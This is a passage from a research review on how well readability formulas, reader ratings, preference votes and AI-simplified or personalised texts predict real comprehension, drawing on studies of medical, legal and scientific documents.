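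That result came from a single collection of English texts, and later tests on more collections were less favorable. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) describes work by Grossman and Chen, who tested ten open models on 14 collections. The models beat the best formula on only six, and on average the two approaches did about equally well.

Thieffry and Martinc then tested whether better instructions would help. They asked five open models to predict the level that teachers or publishers had given each text. Reasoning before answering raised the correlation by 0.136, on average, in models trained to do it. Asking other models to write out an analysis first raised it by only 0.006. Showing the model one labeled example for each level raised the average correlation from 0.603 to 0.646, and more examples did not improve it further. The researchers ran the best combination,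 Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning and one example per level, on the complete collections.

| Collection | Language model | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela: English news rewritten for US grades 2 to 12 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| OneStopEnglish: news rewritten for three levels of learner | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| WeeBit: English texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slovene school textbooks | 0.75 | 0.44 |

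On all three English collections, the best formula was average sentence length alone. Its score on Newsela overstates how well it works, because Newsela's writers shorten sentences to lower the reading level, and sentence length largely measures that editing. On the Slovene textbooks, every formula was weak, and the language model had its largest lead.

The models in this test were small, and stronger ones may match teachers' levels more closely. But matching those levels is a poor guide to comprehension if the levels do not predict it, and in Vajjala and Lučić's study they did not. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, and found that language models poorly predicted reading ease as measured by eye movements. Later models could do better, though the study found no general improvement from older methods to newer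 ones.

A language model is probably most useful as a judge when it identifies a specific problem, such as an undefined term. In the comparison by Cachola and colleagues, Llama 3.3 gave the acronym-heavy abstract 1 out of 5 and the breath-test summary 4. A model would be less likely to flag a familiar word that misleads readers, such as "common" in a warning about side effects.

### The case for keeping formulas

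Repeatability is one clear advantage formulas have over language models. The same program gives a text the same grade every time, and anyone can check the arithmetic. When Thieffry and Martinc ran one model twice on the same 567 texts, with randomness turned off but on different hardware, 11.3% of its ratings changed, or 23.1% when the prompt included one example per level. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's answers have become more long-winded since the last release needs a measure that changes only when the answers do.

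Formulas also work better when texts differ greatly in difficulty. Flesch-Kincaid's correlation with the assigned level was 0.91 on Newsela, which runs from second grade to twelfth, and 0.61 on WeeBit. On the 60 science summaries, all written for adults, its correlation with ratings was 0.16. These figures are not strictly comparable, because ratings are a different standard from assigned levels and Newsela favors formulas, but the pattern fits a coarse measure. Such a measure can separate a children's story from a legal contract but is nearly useless for choosing between two competent summaries.

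This supports using a formula to flag very hard text. If a chatbot's answer to a patient scores at grade 17, someone should check it for long sentences and unexplained terms. Some flags will be false, as when an answer has to repeat a drug's name, but a person can dismiss those in seconds. We can conclude much less from a low score, since the ambiguous instruction about pain would pass any threshold.

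A readability formula is also a poor target for writers or for training models. It was fitted to texts whose writers were not trying to satisfy it, and in those texts short sentences tended to go with simple content. A writer who splits up sentences can reach a grade 6 score without making the content simpler, and may cut the "unless" or "because" that connected the parts of the advice.

For plain-language summaries, Cachola and colleagues recommend dropping Flesch-Kincaid and combining Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau with a language model's assessment. The eye-tracking results support using those two formulas. Health researchers who have years of Flesch-Kincaid grades to compare against could still report the grade alongside the other measures, as a description of sentence and word length.

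## Do users' ratings and preference votes show that they understood?

A readability formula doesn't account for who is reading, and the easiest way to do so is to ask the reader for a rating or a vote. A clarity rating records perceived understanding, which is how well readers say they understood. Ratings and votes can replace a comprehension test only if people can tell when they have understood something. Psychologists were testing this ability long before chatbots existed.

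### How well readers judge their own comprehension

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short texts on the Black Death, inflation and media politics. Each student read three texts, two of which ended with a pair of contradictory sentences. For example, one version of the politics text stated that voters' preferences fluctuated frequently and then explained "this stability". The researchers warned the students about contradictions, showed them examples and asked them to look for more. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

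Many students missed a contradiction and still gave themselves a 3 or a 4. The share was 6% for one-paragraph texts in which the last sentence referred back to the contradicted fact with a phrase like "this stability", and 51% for three-paragraph texts in which the contradiction appeared as a new conclusion.

The ratings differed little between students who found a contradiction and those who missed it. In the study, students gave a 3 or a 4 in 97 of the 122 cases where they found the contradiction (80%) and in 45 of the 66 where they missed it (68%). Someone who misses one contradiction may have understood the rest of the text, but in medical advice the one exception a reader misses can be the part that matters.

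Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. That would explain why people can misread the familiar word "common" in a warning about side effects without noticing.

Later research supports the finding that people judge their comprehension poorly. In a typical study, each person reads several texts, rates how well they understood each one and is tested on it. The researchers then check whether each person scored best on the texts they rated highest. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between ratings and scores.

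It is possible to estimate what a correlation of that size would mean for a vote between two answers. If ratings and test scores both follow a bell curve, the chance that a reader understood the higher-rated text better is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

With *r* = 0.24, this gives about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. The people in these studies were learners, and someone worried about a symptom may monitor their reading more carefully or less carefully than learners do.

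Poor tests could also produce a low correlation between readers' ratings of their understanding and their test scores, but Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (*Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, 1987) ruled that out for their own experiments. They concluded that readers probably judge how familiar the subject is, not what they learned from the text. If so, a person who has had high blood pressure for years might rate an answer about a new drug as clear because they know the topic. Readers judged their understanding more accurately after a pretest that showed them how much they knew.

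### Why smooth text can raise confidence

The style of an explanation can affect people's judgment of how much they have learned because they don't have direct access to their own understanding. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes the feeling of comprehension as an inference, which misleading evidence can distort.

Experiments with lectures show that people can think they learned more when they didn't. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning*, the same instructor delivered a lecture in two ways, either gesturing, moving around and varying their pitch, or hunching over a podium and reading from notes in a monotone. People who saw the polished version thought they had learned more, but both groups scored about the same on a memory test, whether they took it immediately or a day later. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor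 experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) describes this as a frequent result.

Not every kind of smoothness has this effect. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016), a post on the teaching blog Improve with Metacognition, argues that a poor photocopy is unlikely to make students think they understand an article less, because they have better clues, such as whether they recognize its key terms. In a chatbot's answer, the effect probably comes from the prose rather than the typeface. Chatbots write confidently and grammatically on almost any subject, so their answers contain few stumbles that would prompt a reader to stop and check. This is an inference from research on lectures and textbooks. Testing it directly would require the same readers to rate AI text and take a comprehension test on it.

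### Summaries that readers rated alike

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. Four prompts each specified one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), a fifth specified all four, and the sixth specified none. The researchers then recruited 150 US adults without medical training through Mechanical Turk and collected five responses to each of the 350 summaries. Three-quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

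Participants did not know who or what had written a summary. With the text still on the screen, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the scientists did the study, how they did it and what they found. They also rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. The summary then disappeared and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw it again next to the original abstract and rated how much it covered, how accurate it was and whether it added useful background.

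The ratings were similar for human and AI summaries. None of the six AI versions scored significantly higher than the human one on any rating, and only one scored significantly lower, on background. The version that GPT-4 wrote to be simple received the lowest ratings for simplicity. But readers of the human summaries did significantly better on the same multiple-choice questions.

The AI versions scored as easier to read on Flesch-Kincaid, SMOG and the Automated Readability Index. A developer who relied on these formulas would have picked the summaries that people understood less well, and readers' ratings would have given little reason to choose either version.

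Differences in recall were not statistically significant, so the recall test does not support the multiple-choice result, although the paper's discussion implies that it does. The recall measure was also crude, because it counted the words a reader's account shared with the summary, which penalized people who used their own words.

The multiple-choice questions may also be flawed. Llama 3 wrote them and people checked them, but Guo and colleagues do not say which text Llama 3 worked from. If it was the human summary, some questions may have covered facts that the AI versions left out. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might write summaries that people understand as well as the human ones. GPT-4's age matters less for the other finding, that ratings did not reflect a difference in test scores, because that finding depends on how people judge what they read.

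### How ratings can predict scores and still miss the gap

Guo and colleagues also found that people who rated a summary more highly tended to score slightly better on questions about it. The coefficients ranged from 0.037 for simplicity to 0.048 for faithfulness. If the test score is the share of questions answered correctly, a rating one standard deviation above average went with a score about four or five percentage points higher, whereas one question out of three is worth 33 points.

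With a link that weak, ratings may not show which version people understood better. Comprehension scores in the study had a standard deviation of about 34 points, so the coefficients correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.1. Suppose the human summaries raised scores by 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. If comprehension were the only reason for ratings to differ between versions, the human summaries' ratings would be higher by about 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03 standard deviations. With around 190 complete responses per version, a simple comparison of two versions can reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is ten times as large.

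Some of the link may also come from the readers rather than the summaries. Someone who finds a topic interesting may read more carefully, score higher and give kinder ratings, whichever version they see. The researchers adjusted for how each person and each abstract did overall, but that does not account for a particular person's interest in a particular topic. Ratings might therefore help identify a reader who is lost but be almost useless for telling which of two texts is clearer.

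The coefficients come from the main analysis of what predicts comprehension, which used only 459 of the 1,750 responses collected, or 26%. The researchers first dropped incomplete responses, which left 1,346, and used all of these to compare the seven versions. For the main analysis, they also removed people who failed an attention check and those whose completion time fell outside the middle half. The time rule excluded slow readers, who may be the ones having trouble. The attention check asked about the text's main topic, so it could also have excluded people who had trouble understanding the text.

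Careless responses were a reasonable concern, though. Participants who called themselves experts on a topic averaged about 24% on the multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from random clicking with four options. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence, but carelessness would also explain this result. The coefficients in the full set of 1,346 were similar, from 0.026 to 0.040, so the exclusions did not create the link between ratings and scores.

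The exclusions matter more for the study's test of ten automatic metrics. In the smaller set, only QAEval significantly predicted comprehension. This metric generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a program can find the answers in the summary. Its coefficient was 0.039, about the same as for the human ratings. Two measures of coherence narrowly missed significance. In the full set, five of the ten metrics had p-values below 0.05. SARI, a metric designed for simplified text, did not significantly predict comprehension in either set.

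### Votes on which plan would help

Votes between two answers could be better evidence than ratings if people choose the answer that helps them more. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They built a website called Planorama, where 126 users worked through math and trivia questions using AI-written plans, which are step-by-step instructions for reaching the answer. Half of the 300 questions were math, and each question had two plans. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 and Llama 3 wrote the plans.

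In the main procedure, users first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer the question more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The website then assigned them one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time. Users had up to three minutes per question, with a calculator for math and a Wikipedia search for trivia. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long the user took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

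Only eight or nine people followed each plan, on average, so a plan could look good because it happened to go to skilled users. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. An item here is a question paired with a plan. If user *j* has skill θ and item *i* has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

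P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

The value γ describes how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones. For correct answers, the model also uses the time the user took, which should rise with difficulty and fall with skill. Both plans are for the same question, so any difference in difficulty comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

Suppose γ is 1, users with a skill of 1 succeed 80% of the time with plan A, and users with a skill of −0.5 succeed 60% of the time with plan B. A has the higher success rate, but the formula gives it a difficulty of −0.39, compared with −0.91 for B. A user of average skill, 0, would succeed about 60% of the time with A and 71% with B, so B is the better plan.

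The researchers then checked how often users voted for the more helpful plan. They ran the same check on several automatic substitutes for the votes, including six reward models.

| Method of choosing the plan | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, following both plans itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |
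| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

No method reached 63% accuracy. The users' votes were right on about 54% of the 300 questions, with a margin of error of about six points, so they may have been no better than chance. On trivia, the reward models agreed with the users' votes 60% to 66% of the time but picked the more helpful plan only slightly more often than chance.

These percentages probably understate how accurate the votes were, because the measure of helpfulness is itself uncertain. If two plans have true success rates of 60% and 70% and eight people try each, the better plan will come out ahead only about 66% of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong in about a third of cases. The researchers' data on speed should raise the 66% somewhat, but it is still far below 100% for plans that are close in quality.

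A second comparison avoids this problem. Because the website assigned plans at random, some users got the plan they had voted for and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast in nearly every comparison. This also counts against the idea that the majority vote is misleading but each person knows what works for them.

### What the voters were responding to

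Users tended to prefer plans with fewer and shorter steps. On trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and on math they preferred plans with repetitive wording, which may look orderly. A handful of such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences, but none of the variation in helpfulness for math and about 5% for trivia. Shorter trivia plans did help people more, so the preference for brevity was partly justified.

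On 129 of the 300 questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Five people who followed the preferred plan typed its phrase into the search box and landed on the page for *John Carter*. Two-thirds of those who used the preferred plan answered correctly, compared with everyone who used the other plan. This would have been hard to foresee by reading the plans.

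Planorama measures whether people use a plan successfully, which is close to measuring comprehension but not the same. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and by GPT-4o on unhelpful plans, and most involved a correct step carried out badly. A person can understand an instruction to multiply and still get the answer wrong, or understand a search instruction and get poor results from the search engine. People can also solve a question despite a plan they did not follow. The experiment shows that votes are poor evidence that an answer will work for the person using it. A separate test of what the plans meant to users could show how much of the gap between votes and success was due to misunderstanding.

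### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A vote may also depend on whether the reader believes the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 answers, on academic subjects or trivia, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. In one experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

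People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

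The study shows that people treated length as a sign of quality when it was not one. It does not show that longer explanations reduce comprehension, because confidence here means believing that the model is right, and a reader can understand a false explanation. Planorama's users, however, preferred shorter plans, and the abuse survivors described earlier found long advice overwhelming, so a developer cannot fix the problem by penalizing length on the assumption that voters always favor more text.

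Wording about uncertainty was more useful. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues used this to simulate a model whose wording matched its internal probability, by counting only the responses in which the two matched. People's confidence in those responses tracked the model's accuracy more closely, so readers can use wording about uncertainty when it reflects the model's own uncertainty.

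### What votes record that a test leaves out

One reply to these findings is that people want more from an answer than to understand it. A comprehension test covers the facts the tester chose, so an answer can do well on it while being cold, answering the wrong question or being much longer than necessary. If readers understand two answers equally well, the test cannot separate them, but a vote for the shorter one records a real benefit. People's reactions can also reveal problems the tester did not think of, as the abuse survivors' comments did.

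Balepur and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that training models only on what helps people succeed could become paternalistic, and they argue that preferences should still shape how a model presents its help.

This is a good reason to keep collecting votes, but only as evidence of what people like. It also cannot explain the Planorama result, because the website asked users which plan would help them solve the question accurately and quickly, not which had the better tone or general appeal. Guo's participants similarly rated how easy a summary was to understand. In both studies, people's judgments of usefulness or clarity were a poor guide to which text worked better.

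Collecting more votes may not make up for voters' weak judgment, because their mistakes are probably not independent. If they were, and each voter had a 55% chance of picking the clearer answer, the majority of 1,000 voters would almost always be right, and a company with millions of users could get a reliable result from very weak judges. But voters share habits, such as trusting familiar words and orderly steps. Where a shared habit leads most of them to the worse answer, more votes make the wrong result look more certain.

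Votes are likely to work better when one answer is plainly confusing. Unexplained jargon or a garbled sentence gives readers the kind of warning they need in Glenberg's account, and the experiments above mostly compared texts that were all fairly competent. A developer could reasonably treat repeated complaints that an answer made no sense as a reason to fix it. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that readers understood, because those who misunderstood without noticing have nothing to report.

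## Do simpler or personalised AI answers raise comprehension?

Many studies of simplified text collect only readers' ratings. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, for example, reports two online experiments that measured only perceived understanding. The experiments below tested readers' comprehension. AI rewrites of documents written for professionals raised scores by 2 to 28 percentage points. Results were mixed when the original texts were already written for the public.

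### The largest experiment

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested 4,563 adults on 31 short texts from six subject areas. The researchers, who work at Google, used the company's Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify each text while keeping its information. They wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions per text without looking at the simplified versions. Participants could not be tested on a subject they had studied. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the original, the simplified version or both.

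Readers who could see the text while answering got 44.3% of the questions right with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. The true gain is probably between 1.6 and 6.3 percentage points. After correcting for guessing, the scores are about 30% and 35%, so most readers still did not know the answer to a typical question.

Simplification raised scores by 3.9 points overall. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Because the six groups were about the same size, these figures imply that scores in biology and literature fell by about two points on average, which could be due to chance. Without the biomedical papers, the average gain would have been under two points.

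Hiding the text before the questions lowered scores by up to nine points for both versions, but readers of the simplified version still scored about four points higher. Readers of the simplified texts also rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale. Confidence rose even in biology and literature, where scores apparently did not. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that gains in confidence are not a good proxy for comprehension.

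Payment may have encouraged participants to hurry, which would have lowered scores in every group. Someone who has just received a diagnosis would probably read more carefully, and simplification might help them either more or less than it helped the participants.

### Hospital letters and medical reports

Some studies of medical documents found much larger gains. In Turin, Bert and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite an invented hospital discharge letter. Among the 341 adults in the study described earlier, the median score was 4 out of 5 with the AI letter and 2 with the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students tested on a longer letter, the median was 4 out of 6 with the AI version and 3 with the original. Participants got one version or the other depending on whether their age was odd or even. This is not true randomization, but it probably didn't favor either letter.

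A readability formula would not have detected the improvement. On the Gulpease index, an Italian formula in which higher scores mean easier text, the adults' letter scored 49.9 before the rewrite and 48.6 after it. In both studies, the rewrite made little difference to how well readers identified the date of a follow-up appointment.

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, used open questions instead of multiple choice. They recruited 48 people whom two German universities had trained to act as patients. Each read an ordinary discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and could consult each letter while answering. Two clinicians checked the answers for facts that doctors had chosen in advance as important for safety. Participants fully stated 45.7% of these facts with the AI letter and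 38.5% with the original.

| Kind of information | Fully stated, original letter | Fully stated, GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

The original letter listed medicines in a condensed table, while GPT-4 explained in sentences what each drug was for. Plain wording helped less when readers had to connect several facts, such as recognizing that trembling can mean low blood sugar and calls for action. Even with the AI letter, at least half of the readers missed each of six facts, five of which required understanding rather than recall. This fits Kintsch's distinction between understanding a text and understanding the situation it describes.

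In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) gave 576 patients at a clinic for mouth, jaw and face surgery in Mainz one of five kinds of report, either as written by a doctor or as simplified by ChatGPT. Patients answered 82.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the simplified reports and 62.2% with the originals. The gain was about 27 percentage points for the discharge summary and the MRI scan report, and about 10 points for the pathology report, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 439 patients finished the comprehension questions, and slightly more of those who dropped out had the original reports.

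The smallest gain came from a newer model. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 803 Mechanical Turk workers to read either a brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. Average comprehension scores were 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. Simplification made no difference to anxiety, and people who understood more were slightly more anxious.

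None of these participants were reading about their own illness. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that patients who received AI summaries before seeing a surgeon rated the conversation more favorably, but those ratings don't measure what the patients understood. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomized trials in which neurosurgery patients receive plain-language versions of their medical documents. Those trials also focus on the quality of communication.

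### Supreme Court rulings

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested simplification outside medicine. In July 2023, 120 people each read summaries of five US Supreme Court cases, drawn from a set of 15. For each case, they were randomly assigned either a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia or one that GPT-4 had written at a seventh-grade level.

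Readers identified the area of law 96% of the time, whichever summary they saw. They identified which side the court had favored about 80% of the time with GPT-4's summaries, roughly 11 percentage points more than with Justia's. This question had only two options, so guessing would score 50%. The cases were also well known, and the experiment had no group that read no summary, so it is unclear how many people already knew the outcome.

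The gain may be partly due to GPT-4's instructions to persuade the reader to agree with the court's conclusion. Such instructions would make the outcome hard to miss without necessarily making the reasoning clearer, and the test had no questions about the reasoning.

### A trial that found no overall difference

Researchers at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia compared two human-written summaries for the public from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, with ChatGPT-4o's versions. One summary was about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological support. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread to read either Cochrane's summaries or the AI versions, all in Croatian. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *effectiveness of original vs ai generated plain language summaries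 of systematic reviews*, describes the design as double-blind.

The trial found no overall difference in comprehension, perceived clarity, trust or willingness to try the treatments, though the effect on comprehension varied between the two topics. A trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the lack of a significant difference is, on its own, weak evidence that there was no effect. An additional analysis supported the stronger conclusion that comprehension was equivalent within a set margin, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

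AI text that only matches an expert's may still be useful. A hospital with nobody to write plain-language summaries could have ChatGPT draft them and a clinician check them, and patients might understand them about as well as summaries written by an expert.

### Why the gains differ

The table gives each gain in percentage points of the maximum score or, for Holderried and colleagues, of the facts readers could state. The Turin figures are adjusted for differences between the groups.

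| Experiment | Readers | Text compared with the AI version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert and colleagues | 341 adults | One hospital letter | 28 |
| Stephan and colleagues | 576 clinic patients | Five medical reports | 20 |
| Bert and colleagues | 791 health students | One hospital letter | 15 |
| Ash and colleagues | 120 adults | Lawyers' summaries of 15 rulings | About 11 |
| Holderried and colleagues | 48 patient actors | Three hospital letters | 7 |
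| Guidroz and colleagues | 4,563 adults | 31 texts on six subjects | 4 |
| Alarifi and colleagues | 803 online workers | One brain scan report | 2 |
| Split trial | 133 cancer patients | Two Cochrane summaries | No overall difference |

How well people understood the original explains much of the variation in how much simplifying helped. In Turin, adults with no healthcare background had a median score of only 1 out of 5 with the original letter, which left a rewrite plenty of room to help. The two studies that used MRI reports show the same effect. In Mainz, readers of the originals scored 54% and readers of the simplified versions scored 80%. In the study by Alarifi and colleagues, the scores were 80% and 83%. The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different reports and questions.

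The readers' education probably contributed to the high score on the brain scan report, since about 82% had at least a bachelor's degree. Some readers may also have used chatbots. They earned only 25 cents each, and Xu and Malkin found that many people on the same platform seem to use chatbots to answer surveys. Someone who pasted the original report into a chatbot would have received a simplified version anyway.

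Text written for the public is harder to improve on. The Split trial found no overall gain, and in the study by Guo and colleagues, readers understood human summaries better than GPT-4's. The court experiment is only a partial exception, because Justia's summaries scored 30 on Flesch Reading Ease, a level suited to university graduates, while GPT-4's scored 65. But *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) cites studies that found Cochrane's summaries generally difficult to read too, so the quality of the comparison text may not fully explain the Split result.

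The largest gains also come from studies of one to five documents, so different documents could have given different results. Across the 31 texts that Guidroz and colleagues used, scores on one question rose by 38 points after simplification, while scores on others fell. An average over many texts is a better guide to what a chatbot's users can expect than a result from a few.

The model's age does not explain the pattern. GPT-4, released in 2023, produced the largest gain and ChatGPT 5.2 the smallest. A newer model might still do better with the same text and readers, but none of these experiments tested that.

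### Personalized summaries

Simplification gives every reader the same text, while personalization adapts the text to what one person knows and wants to find out. In *RELAY*, Chan and colleagues had 50 people read three of Cochrane's expert-written summaries and then three personalized ones, each about a different medical review. For each personalized summary, participants first asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the review's abstract. A model then wrote the summary from the abstract, guided by that conversation and without access to the expert's version.

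GPT-4o drafted the test questions, and medical annotators picked which ones to use. The questions covered why the researchers did each review and what they found, but not the details of their methods. Some needed only recall, and others required more thought. People answered the same questions about a review whether they read the expert's summary or a personalized one.

Participants averaged 9.03 points across the three expert summaries and 9.83 across the three personalized ones, a gain of 0.80, give or take about 0.6. Of the 50 people, 27 scored higher with personalized summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Most of the declines were a single point, but five were larger, and in some of those the conversation had led to speculation or drifted away from the main findings.

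The gain may not come from personalization. Participants discussed the research with a chatbot before they read the personalized summary, so they had more chances to learn the answers. The personalized summaries also always came second, so practice could have raised scores. Practice is a less likely explanation because scores jumped at the switch instead of rising steadily, but the conversation could still have caused that jump. To isolate the effect of personalization, the study would have needed a group that had the same conversation and then read a standard AI summary.

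Chan and colleagues measured how much personalisation reduced accuracy in a separate test without readers. They had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the participant. The profile was either a list of facts or a first-person life story. GPT-5.2 then checked the summaries for accuracy. The table shows the results for summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote.

| Version | Participant's questions covered | Claims supported by the abstract | Added explanations confirmed in medical literature |
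|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalized | 42.5% | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| With a list of facts about the reader | 56.4% | 95.2% | 50.9% |
| With the reader's life story | 55.7% | 92.3% | 48.8% |

The share of claims that the abstract did not support rose from 2.4% to 7.7% with the life story. The check behind the last column used only five short extracts from medical papers and may have missed relevant evidence, so the column does not show that half of the added explanations were false. Some of the smaller models also reinforced biased ideas about protected groups. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did so most often, in 6.5% of its summaries with the life story, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did so in none of theirs.

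The list of facts looks like the better choice for GPT-5.2, because it covered as many of the reader's questions as the life story with fewer unsupported claims. But nobody took a comprehension test on these versions, so it is unclear how much the less accurate life story would improve a reader's understanding.

### What simplification leaves out or changes

A rewrite can omit facts, add false ones or change the meaning of what it keeps. GPT-4 left out 5 of the 72 safety-related facts in the three German discharge letters, or one to two per letter. Holderried and colleagues excluded these facts from the main comparison for both versions. If the facts had been counted, and no reader of the AI letters could state them while readers of the originals stated them as often as the other facts, the AI letters' lead would have fallen from about 7 points to 4. The researchers report that including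 all 72 facts did not change the overall pattern.

Other studies counted errors in different ways. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 11% of the AI summaries contained invented information, but patients still rated the summaries more useful than the original reports. August, Lo and colleagues (*Know Your Audience*, 2024) found incorrect information in 14 of 120 short passages that GPT-3, a much older model, had written about scientific papers. They replaced all 14 before showing the summaries to readers. A 2026 study in Madrid also found oversimplification, invented clinical details and incoherence in simplified medical reports, according to *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026).

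Stephan and colleagues found no such losses when they had ChatGPT simplify each of their five reports ten times and compared all 50 versions with checklists of the original content. However, independent experts did not check the meaning of every version, and a checklist may not catch a fact that is present but slightly wrong.

One of the examples Guidroz and colleagues use to illustrate their largest gains contains this kind of error. The original text calls a lung disease "increasingly recognized", which the simplified version changes to "becoming more common". But doctors can recognize a disease more often without more people having it. The same simplified version raised scores on a question about the disease's effect on the lungs by 38 points, so a rewrite can teach one fact much better while distorting another.

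The researchers had tried to limit such errors by scoring the instructions they gave the simplifying model. One model rated the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10. Another broke the original into separate claims and looked for each of them in the rewrite. A false addition cost 4 penalty points, a missing claim 2 and a loss of detail 1. The score for a set of instructions was

score = average readability − (average penalty points / 10)

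On this scale, a one-point gain in readability outweighs two false additions per text. The researchers set the penalties by judging for themselves how serious each error was. A developer simplifying drug instructions would need much heavier penalties.

Simplifying an answer while keeping every fact can make it longer, because explaining a technical detail takes more words than deleting it. In the study by August and colleagues, passages taken from the original papers averaged 483 words. GPT-3's simplest summaries averaged 259 words when it could drop details. When the researchers used a later model and required it to explain the details, the simplest summaries averaged 1,005 words. The longer version may be better for a patient who needs every warning, but only if they read all of it.

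### Do people with low health literacy gain most?

People who know little about medicine seem to gain more from simpler text than people who know a lot. In the Turin study of adults, the AI letter raised scores by 1.67 points out of 5 among those without a healthcare background and by 0.46 among those with one. Similarly, August and colleagues found that readers new to a topic rated the simplest expert-written summaries as much easier than text from the original papers, while readers who knew the topic well rated the two about equally easy. The knowledgeable readers also skipped more sections of the simple versions. Readers overall skipped the section on the study's limitations most often.

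There is much less evidence on health literacy, which is different from medical knowledge. Adults in Turin who rated their health literacy as sufficient scored higher with either letter, so the rewrite did not close that gap. Among readers of the AI letter, university graduates did better than people who had left education after middle school. Education made no detectable difference among readers of the original, perhaps because that letter was too hard for nearly everyone. If so, the rewrite may have helped educated readers more. But these results come from separate analyses of each letter's readers, which do not directly test whether the gains differed by education.

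The other experiments do not settle whether weaker readers benefit more. Ash and colleagues found larger benefits for people without a college education in their ratings of the summaries but not in their test scores. Chan and colleagues found no link between health literacy and gains from the personalized setting, in a group of 50 people who mostly read well. Guidroz and colleagues found larger gains on harder questions, but that does not show that weaker readers gained more. Only 3% of their participants either had not finished high school or declined to give their education level.

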